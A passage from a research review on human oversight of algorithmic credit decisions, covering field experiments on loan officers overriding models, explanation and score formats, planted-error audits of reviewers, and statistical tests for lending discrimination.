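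Attention probably mattered as well. Chan's participants made a single loan decision, and the explanation described the borrower they were judging. The Commission's participants went through 12 pairs, each with up to six characteristics and a grade for each. They could not remove the grades from the screen, but they could overlook them. Their pay depended on performance, as it did for the Chan participants who avoided explanations. The Commission's participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, which is consistent with wilful ignorance, though ordinary inattention would produce the same result.

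Professional loyalty may make bank employees less willing to override a model than Chan's online participants were. In the Commission's interviews, people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company policy. Employees might act differently if company policy were to challenge the model. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that working loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to challenge it.

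### Combining an explanation with what the reviewer knows

Chan's second experiment tested whether people understand when an explanation would help them, and did not involve discrimination. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full time for a professional certificate.

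The amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% when they had this information, as if knowing about the certificate had made the explanation unnecessary. The information should have made the explanation more valuable, because the certificate gives participants a good reason to distrust a high-risk label caused by the gap, but not one caused by large debts. The amount they were willing to pay rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial took them through this reasoning.

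Bank employees face the same problem when they have soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record in a database. The adviser in the severance case knew why the customer had no current income and knew that the form had no way to record the reason. An adviser who knew only about the severance payment would have had to guess whether the missing income had turned the light red.

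## Do loan officers improve on the algorithm in real lending?

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 but also overrides 5% of the 980 correct ones, which adds 49 new errors. After the review, 57 decisions are wrong instead of 20, even though the reviewer caught more than half of the model's mistakes.

The same reviewer would be useful with a weaker model. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $f$ the share of wrong ones the reviewer fixes, and $s$ the share of correct ones the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

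$$ef > (1-e)s, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{s}{f+s}.$$

If a reviewer fixes 60% of the model's errors ($f = 0.6$) and spoils 5% of its correct recommendations ($s = 0.05$), review helps only when the model is wrong more than 7.7% of the time. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer who fixes the same share of errors has to spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations to help. Reviewers therefore have to become more selective about overriding a bank's model as it improves.

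The bank may still profit from a reviewer who makes more errors than the model. In the earlier example, the bank earned €600 on a loan that was repaid and lost €5,400 on one that wasn't. Suppose all 12 corrected errors were loans to people who would have defaulted, and all 49 new errors were refusals of people who would have repaid. The bank saves €64,800 and gives up €29,400, so it is €35,400 better off, while 49 good payers are refused loans. Findings about the same reviewers in real lending can therefore differ depending on whether a study measures profit, defaults, wrongful rejections or differences between groups.

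### Overriding the right cases

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, but how much better depended on what the evaluators could see.

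Tian Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so accepting its recommendation was usually right. The gains came from the fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake, and disagreeing with it too often made the results worse. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more when they weighed applications differently from the algorithm, but these differences did not themselves improve decisions.

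Disagreement was more useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict the factors behind it. It might, for example, recommend refusing someone while listing a steady job and a clean repayment record among its main factors. That list gives an evaluator a reason to doubt this particular recommendation, rather than algorithms in general. The researchers encouraged evaluators to challenge the AI by showing them its rationale. According to Lu, this did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more often correct.

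Lu says the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. He calls this a gain in fairness because a wrongful rejection harms someone who should have got the loan. But the result doesn't show that the collaboration reduced discrimination, since the people who benefited could have come mostly from a group that was already doing well.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1+1 > 2?*, did look at differences between women and men. In a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, they again varied how much information evaluators had and whether the machine's output came with an explanation. Evaluators who had either a lot of information or explanations, but not both, could not improve on the machine. When they had both, fewer borrowers defaulted than when the machine decided alone, and gender gaps shrank.

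Lu and Zhang think the combination made people reconsider their first impression. Evaluators connected newly available details with others they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed a mistake by the machine. If they are right, an explanation is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to compare it with.

A smaller gender gap could benefit either sex. On the Asian platform described earlier, staff favoured women, so reducing their bias would have meant approving more men who would have repaid.

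The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of referring borderline cases to people, as German banks do when the traffic light shows yellow. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine cases whose features do not form a consistent pattern. A bank could not find all such cases from the score alone, because a file can contain conflicting signals and still get a confident score. Based on simulations, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest instead, in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, that people should assess new applicants, provided the lender can reduce the reviewers' biases, and that models should assess returning ones.

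### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then reintroduced loan officers for two reasons. A new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how much the model could raise rates for high-risk borrowers, and growing competition pushed the company to lend to a broader range of businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more.

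The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer. The loan officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who helped the applicant apply. The loan officer then makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

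These reviewers often overrode the model. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also tended to lend more, for longer and at lower rates.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
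| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (estimated for the model) | ¥12,109 | ¥13,153 |

By this estimate, the officers raised the average profit by 8.6%, but their contribution varied enormously. It averaged ¥209 per ¥100,000 lent (0.209%), with a standard deviation of about ¥6,160. Officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, and their worst decisions lost roughly twice as much as their best ones gained.

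The average gain also depends on what borrowers would have done if the company had followed the model. Chen and colleagues assume a borrower given half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In their worked example, the model recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took ¥100,000, on which the company earned ¥5,933. The researchers assume the borrower would have taken only ¥50,000 under the model's limit, for a profit of ¥3,491, so they credit the officer with the ¥2,442 difference.

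But the model's limit would have covered the whole ¥100,000. If the borrower had taken that amount at the higher rate, the company would have earned about ¥6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it about ¥1,049.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more, even after controlling for borrowers' characteristics. But officers may give higher limits to businesses that need more money, which would produce the same pattern. The assumption matters because the officers' effect on profit came mainly from changes to the loan amount.

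The researchers also assume that following the model's recommendation would not have changed a borrower's chance of default, even when the model recommended no loan. The estimate therefore leaves out the benefit of any default the company would have avoided by refusing a loan as the model recommended. This probably matters less here than at most banks, because the company nearly always recovers at least the money it lent. If other methods fail, it may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. Because there were so few real losses, Chen and colleagues could not test whether the officers made defaults more or less likely.

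### Soft information, personal ties and tired officers

Chen and colleagues then compared the officers' contribution to profit in different circumstances. The table converts their results into yuan per ¥100,000 lent. Each figure compares loans made in that circumstance with other loans.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +¥370 |
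| Comment discussed the business's prospects | 14% | +¥220 |
| Comment mentioned support from family | 13% | +¥460 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +¥440 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +¥220 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −¥1,000 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote region | 13% | −¥600 |
| Officer had fallen behind on approvals | 41% | −¥700 |
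| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −¥1,470 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −¥480 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −¥230 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −¥380 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Similar facts helped the German customer with the severance payment. However, officers may write more when they have a strong case for changing the recommendation, so a bank would not necessarily earn more by requiring longer comments.

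The next three rows suggest that officers sometimes changed recommendations for reasons that had little to do with the borrower's ability to repay. They seem to have been more lenient with people from their own province. Loan officers were also supposed to visit customer officers to deter them from misrepresenting applications, but remote regions were harder to reach. A large screen at the company showed every loan officer's progress in real time, and loan officers added less value when their approvals so far that day were below the median for all officers over the same period of the previous week.

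Chen and colleagues interpret the rows about other loans and repeated document requests as signs of algorithm aversion. A model that can combine thousands of variables should have an advantage when a borrower owes money to several lenders. The officers' dashboard flagged these cases, but officers did not leave enough of the decision to the model. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model."

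But this evidence of aversion is indirect. An officer who trusted the model could still misjudge a complicated case, and one who asked to see a bank statement again might just be careful. The effect of repeated document requests was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together. The last two rows are rough measures of mental fatigue.

### When the company began to count defaults

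Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for assessing its loan officers. They received a salary and a bonus, and felt pressure to approve more loans. From 1 July, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. In the second half, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than in the first. The losses from shared origins and remote customer officers shrank and were no longer statistically significant. But losses grew when officers had fallen behind their colleagues' pace or showed signs of algorithm aversion. Fatigue had a significant effect only in the second half.

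One explanation is that officers who had to answer for defaults put more effort into each case, which helped when they had useful information that the model lacked but hurt when they wrongly believed they did. The comparison can't establish this, because every officer moved to the new system at once. At about the same time, the company separated its loan approval department from its sales department, which could have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications.

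The new policy also resembles the pay scheme at the British lender described earlier, where examiners lost bonuses over early defaults and turned away profitable immigrant and older applicants. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the Chinese officers became more cautious about some groups, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applications it rejects. They argue that this hardly affects their comparison, since officers rarely refused a loan that the model had approved, so both had turned down almost all the missing applicants. But some of those applicants would have repaid, and human review failed to catch these wrongful rejections.

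### Human and machine underwriters side by side

A more direct way to compare people with a model is to let each decide some applications alone. A large American car lender did this after it introduced automated underwriting in 2013. It randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the machine or human underwriters, which resulted in about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared how these loans turned out.

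The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans had a default rate 1.6 points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, so part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse on risky and complicated loans, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable. This goes against the common idea that banks should automate easy cases and give the hard ones to people. Chen and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Liu (2022), who found that loan officers at another Chinese lender used fewer pieces of data than a machine learning model and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

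Incentives explain some of the difference too. The lender had to compete for loans, and underwriters were more likely to win one if they offered a lower interest rate. If a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, high-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below this limit and offered them especially low rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for the machine's loans than for the human underwriters' loans.

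The underwriters in this experiment worked without the machine's recommendations, so it does not show what happens when people review them. The machine's advantage may shrink when conditions change quickly. Khoei argues in *When Models Fail* that a lender needs time to collect new data and retrain its model after a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas human underwriters can adapt immediately.

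### Where extra discretion helped

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. Their experiment covered 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods or services to other businesses and let them pay later. These creditors used Credit2B, an online platform whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them a slider to move the recommended credit line up or down.

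Creditors who got the slider departed further from the recommendations. Their increases were larger on average than their cuts, but they did not expand their total lending. Their customers' later payment records and credit scores improved more than in the control group.

Credit risk fell only for private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For companies with either of these, the extra freedom made no measurable difference. Costello and colleagues take this to mean that the model could already extract much of what a person would know about a small business. Models have improved since 2019, so there may now be fewer borrowers about whom people have information the model lacks.

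When several creditors competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but later received more orders. The model predicted only late payment, so a creditor who accepted some extra risk to win business would look mistaken by that measure even if the choice paid off. However, the experiment was fairly short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

Human reviewers at LendingClub, a large American lending platform, changed the price of loans more than access to them. After its algorithm had assessed borrowers, LendingClub randomly selected some for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a poster at the machine learning conference ICML, found that between 2007 and 2020 the verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles.

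The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's predictions. A higher interest rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from the reviewers' ability to spot risk. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly recognised risk the algorithm had missed.

They also suspect that reviewers raised some rates as a precaution. Suppose the algorithm's price is right for safe borrowers but 3 percentage points too low for risky ones, and the reviewers add 1 point for safe borrowers and 3 points for risky ones. Larger increases would predict default, but every safe borrower would pay 1 point too much. To find out how common this was, researchers would need to compare the lender's returns on verified and unverified loans, as Coots and colleagues did for different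 groups.

### Advice that customers trusted more

Human involvement can also affect customers even when it doesn't improve the output. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, using advice about investing in personal loans at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Bankers saw a model's advice and made the final recommendation. They changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

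The researchers then gave money to customers visiting the bank and let them choose investments. After customers made a first choice, one group received advice from the AI alone and a second received advice from a banker working with the AI. A third group also received the banker's AI-assisted advice, but the researchers described it simply as human advice.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for risky investments. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice involving a banker but didn't believe it was more accurate.

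Customers earned more by following the advice, but the same trust could lead them to follow bad advice. If people react similarly to loan decisions, they may be less likely to complain about a wrongful rejection once they hear that an employee has reviewed it, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Which studies measured discrimination?

Most of these studies measured outcomes that matter to the lender:

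| Study | Main outcomes | Did it measure discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrongful rejections, risky approvals | Not directly |
| Lu and Zhang | Defaults, accuracy of predictions | Yes, gender gaps |
| Chen and colleagues | Profit on approved loans | No |
| Jansen and colleagues | Profit, defaults, interest rates | No |
| Costello and colleagues | Late payment, credit scores, orders | No |
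| Woo and colleagues | Interest rates, defaults | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality of advice, customers' choices | No |

A reviewer can improve most of these outcomes and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 good payers in each of two equally large groups. Loan officers correctly override 40 of these refusals in group A and 10 in group B. The bank earns another €30,000, nobody defaults, and wrongful rejections fall from 200 to 150. But group B now has 90 wrongful rejections and group A only 60. This could happen if officers find it easier to get a convincing explanation from applicants who share their background. Reviewers at the Chinese lender were lenient towards people from their own province, which makes this a realistic worry.

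*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) looked for such a gap at a large bank in Peru. In 2012 and 2013, the bank gave small business owners who applied for a loan a psychometric test of personality, intelligence and honesty. It automatically offered a loan to everyone who scored above a threshold and based the amount on the score. Loan officers assessed everyone else, using a site visit and an ordinary credit score.

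Arraiz and colleagues compared women and men who scored close to the threshold. Just below it, where loan officers decided, about 80% of both sexes received an offer. But about 48% of the men took out a new loan within six months, and women were 18 percentage points less likely to do so after controlling for differences such as sales and type of business. Women who borrowed also got loans 61% smaller than men's. Just above the threshold, women and men did not differ significantly in how often they borrowed or how much.

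The researchers think the officers offered women worse terms, so fewer women accepted. An auditor who compared only approval rates would have found nothing wrong. Greater risk does not seem to explain the difference, since women on both sides of the threshold were less likely than men to default. Automatic approval did not increase defaults.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The comparison of new loans covered only 279 applicants, and the change in the gap at the threshold was only marginally significant. The loan amounts included borrowing from other lenders. When Arraiz and colleagues used the bank's own, smaller set of loan amounts, the gap was in the same direction but was not significant. The bank was new to small business lending, and the researchers cite evidence that less experienced loan officers show more gender bias.

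The Peruvian study compares officers' discretion with automatic approval, so it does not show whether officers would correct a model that was biased against women. To test that in real lending, researchers would need to first measure a model's bias, then compare its recommendations for each group with the officers' final decisions and the borrowers' repayment.

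## Which changes to the review process help people catch errors?

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, reviewers overrode the algorithm more selectively once they could see its rationale, and loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender behaved differently once they were assessed on defaults. A bank may therefore be able to improve review without changing the model or the staff, by changing what reviewers see, which cases reach them, how it explains recommendations, and how much attention they can give each case.

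### A full score or a yes/no signal

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that people made worse lending decisions when shown a risk score than when shown a yes or no, even though a score contains more information. The researchers recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each participant decided on 50 simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time, and paid participants 10 cents for each correct decision.

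Every participant worked through ten applications in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they saw only whether the estimate was above a cut-off.

| What the reviewer saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and yes/no signal, cut-off at 30 | 69% |
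| Application and yes/no signal, cut-off at 50 | 74% |
| Application and yes/no signal, cut-off at 70 | 67% |

The signal with a cut-off at 50 worked better than all the alternatives, and reviewers decided about three seconds faster with it than with the full score. The full score was not significantly better than no AI.

The signal probably helped because reviewers gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment, but the reviewer dislikes how recently the applicant started their job. A reviewer who sees "60" may refuse, while one who sees only "above 50" might assume the midpoint between 50 and 100, roughly 75, and approve. The drawback is that an estimate of 95 also looks weaker than it is.

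To choose the cut-off, Dreyfuss and Hoong considered what happens when a bank moves it slightly. The applicants between the old and new cut-offs get a different signal, and some reviewers may become more or less willing to follow it. If few reviewers change their behaviour, and those who follow the signal are fairly typical, the best cut-off is close to the point where someone who knew only the AI's estimate would be indifferent between approving and refusing. If the lender gains $G$ from a loan that is repaid and loses $L$ on one that isn't, this is the repayment probability $q$ at which

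$$qG = (1-q)L, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the experiment, both kinds of mistake cost the same, so $q$ was 50%. For the bank in the earlier example, which gains €600 if a loan is repaid and loses €5,400 if the borrower defaults, $q$ is 90%, equivalent to its 10% cut-off for default risk. A badly placed cut-off leads to bad advice. In the experiment, for instance, a cut-off at 30 produced a "yes" signal for applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, which is below the 50% needed to justify a loan.

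The experiment shows how to get people to follow good advice, not how to get them to catch bad advice. The AI had all the information the reviewers had and would have been right 82% of the time on its own. An adviser who knows about a severance payment, however, has information the model lacks. If the model's score is close to the cutoff, that information should change the decision, but a yes/no signal doesn't show how close the case was. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a reviewer who weighs all the evidence correctly does best with the full score, and they cite a fact-checking experiment in which simplified signals did not help.

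Another common suggestion is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. This made no systematic difference here, but the test was weaker because participants saw the AI's output first in only about 10% of cases.

### Warning about uncertain cases or withholding the recommendation

A bank that refers uncertain cases to human reviewers has to decide whether to show reviewers the model's recommendation. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two options. Under selective abstention, the reviewer decides without seeing the recommendation. Under selective friction, the reviewer sees the recommendation with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

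They measure uncertainty with entropy. For an estimated default risk $p$, this is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when $p$ is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would flag every estimate between about 32% and 68%. That suits a model that sorts applicants at 50%. A lender with a 10% cut-off would need a different rule, because its closest decisions are at 10%, where entropy is only 0.47.

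Whichever rule the bank uses, it may mostly flag people from groups with little data. In the earlier thin-file example, applicants with full files had scores of 4% or 16%, while those with thin files had 7% or 13%. If the bank flags every score within four points of its 10% cut-off, it flags everyone with a thin file and nobody with a full one. A model can also be miscalibrated for a group that was rare in its training data, in which case some of the flags come from a modelling mistake that the bank could fix.

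If the bank withholds the recommendation, these applicants wait longer, and the decision depends more on which loan officer they get. Withholding it also improves decisions only if people judge uncertain cases better without it. The car lender's records give some reason to doubt that they do, since its human underwriters did worst on risky and complicated loans.

If the bank shows a warning instead, there are four possible outcomes, each of which could reflect good or bad judgement:

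| Uncertain recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Other evidence confirms the risk | The reviewer ignores the flag and defers to the model |
| Approve | Refuse | The reviewer finds a risk the model missed | Prejudice, or distrust of anything with a flag |
| Approve | Approve | Other evidence supports the loan | The reviewer defers, and the borrower may default |
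| Refuse | Approve | The reviewer has information missing from the file | Favouritism |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second row, because these applicants would have got a loan if the bank had followed the model. In the fourth row, review could help people with little credit history, for example when a reviewer asks for rent receipts. Suppose 200 of the flagged applicants would repay, and the model recommends approving half of them. If reviewers approve 15 of the 100 it would refuse, but turn down 25 of the 100 it would approve, the warning has left the group with ten fewer loans.

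This work is a legal and conceptual analysis with no test of reviewers, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. Sargeant and colleagues are pessimistic about overrides, citing a study by Angelova and colleagues as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged, but that study examined pretrial decisions in criminal cases. They do conclude that a warning is easier to defend under British equality law than withholding, because all applicants go through the same process and the reviewer loses no information.

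### Errors that the model does not flag

Both options miss errors that the model makes with high confidence, and both depend on a good measure of confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tested how an AI system could route public-sector work to reviewers, cautions that the system's routing scores were not a validated measure of confidence in the final answer.

A bank can catch some of the errors that flagging misses by also reviewing ordinary cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the AI's detection rate fell from 100% to 60% of detectable errors, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews. These results depend on assumed detection and correction rates.

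Reviewing even a small random sample of decisions could reveal a common error to a bank. If 1% of a model's high-confidence decisions are wrong and reviewers recognise half of those mistakes, a sample of 300 such decisions has a 78% chance of exposing at least one. Sampling is much less likely to reveal a bias if each affected file looks normal on its own.

### Do explanations help customers contest a refusal?

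A customer who contests a refusal is also checking the model, and may be the only person who knows that the data are wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people catch errors. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed each one five invented credit card decisions. Participants imagined they were the applicant and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

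Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful rejections. In the first wrongful rejection, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that did not exist. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and disregarded an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations:

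- The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants.
- A shorter version listed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important they were and whether they had helped or hurt.
- A combined version added sources and averages to the list of factors used.
- The fullest version also gave the exact decision rule.

The table shows the baseline result, then how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups were.

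| | All available data | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data spotted | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one factor spotted | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored information spotted | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident but caught fewer errors in that logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. A bank that chose an explanation by asking customers how confident they felt would have picked one of the worse ones for catching errors.

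Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results can't show whether any of these formats is better than no explanation. The researchers also used their own simplified model of default to decide what counted as an error in the logic. The very high incomes probably made these errors easier to see than most real ones, although real applicants know their own finances better and have more reason to object.

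Still, the results suggest that a customer who is told only the main reasons for a refusal can correct a false record but will often accept a bad rule. To challenge the rule, they need to see what information the bank had but didn't use. How the bank words the challenge process could matter too. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the notices warned participants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave "a valid, appropriate reason". A bank with such a policy will probably hear more about false records than about bad rules. The bank could also ask customers whether the form left anything out, such as a severance payment.

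Explanations for staff have a further limit, since many people avoid them when reading is optional, as Chan's participants did.

### Why a better model can make reviewers less careful

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Suppose that checking a file catches 60% of the model's errors and never overturns a correct recommendation, but the reviewer thinks it worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the model is right 75% of the time, checking adds 15 points, so the reviewer checks and 90% of decisions are correct. If the model is right 85% of the time, checking would add only 9 points, so the reviewer doesn't check and 85% of decisions are correct.

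In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested for this effect in an early experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged whether 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability for a software job. He built the applications from the records of people who took an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

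On average, recruiters with AI did better than those without it. But those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed the recommendation less often and were more accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on a simple count of correct decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, and they did worse than less experienced ones when the AI was perfect.

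The loan specialists, by contrast, did better when they followed the AI more. They knew nothing that the AI had missed, whereas experienced recruiters apparently could correct some of its mistakes. A bank should therefore find out whether its reviewers can improve on the AI's decisions before it encourages them to defer or to disagree.

A bank that upgrades its model should test its reviewers again, since they may have become less careful. Installing a worse model to keep reviewers attentive would be a mistake, because the decisions that nobody reviews would get worse.

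### Planted errors, time and second reviewers

Ordinary records don't show which errors a reviewer missed. A bank can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and stopping them before they take effect. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, suggests a version called mystery shopping, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees. Planted errors may also keep reviewers attentive. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and the bank plants errors in another 3%, a reviewer can expect an error in one file in 20 instead of one in 50.

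*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the catch rate applies only to the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. A reviewer who spots every fake payslip may still miss a coding error at a credit bureau. Catch rates can also be low among experts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which academic journal reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and training helped little.

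A recent test in finance used an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), it checked drafts about companies' finances, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time:

| Lookups allowed per draft | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

In a separate test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the AI reviewer was told that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Dell'Acqua would predict that people also become less careful when they trust the drafts too much, but this test does not show that they do.

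The catch rates also show how banks might divide reviewers' limited time between checking every draft briefly and checking a few thoroughly. If reviewers had time for 900 lookups across 900 drafts, one lookup per draft would catch 32% of the errors. Nine lookups on each of 100 randomly chosen drafts would catch only 11%, because nobody would check the other 800. Concentrating on 100 drafts catches more errors only if the bank can pick 100 that contain more than 32% of them. These rates come from just 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and human reviewers may need more time to understand a file before even one check is useful. Pressure to work quickly can also do harm, as it seemed to at the Chinese lender.

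Adding a second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 70% of errors will together miss 49% if their misses are independent, but still 70% if they always miss the same ones. AI reviewers are prone to making the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth only about two independent votes. Two loan officers who read the same incomplete form and see the same automated recommendation may also make the same mistake, so the second officer might be more useful if they spoke to the applicant before seeing the recommendation.

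## Can statistical tests find bias that a reviewer of single cases cannot see?

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. For every 100 applicants from the second group, it refuses 50 instead of the 40 it would refuse at the first group's rate, so the gap accounts for one in five of that group's refusals. But a reviewer can't tell which ones, because most refused files contain some weakness, such as a recent job change or high debt.

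The pattern appears only when someone counts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ (called 80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the bank needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

applications from each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 50%, $n$ is about 385. A loan officer who handled 20 applications a week, half from each group, would need about nine months to see that many, and would have to keep a tally. A gap of five points instead of ten would take about 1,530 applications from each group.

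### What one file can reveal

A reviewer can find an error from a single file when the file contains the evidence, such as a debt that belongs to someone else or the severance payment that the form had no place for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, gives more examples in its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). An applicant whose debt payments take up 50% of income may seem far above a bank's limit of 36%, yet have enough savings to pay off some debts and get below it. A reviewer can also notice that the documents don't support the stated reason for a refusal, or that staff refused someone unusually quickly.

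But the handbook warns that a single file may show only that the bank followed its own lending criteria. Examiners looking for discrimination therefore ask whether the bank treated similar applicants differently, not whether each decision was correct.

### Working out who belongs to which group

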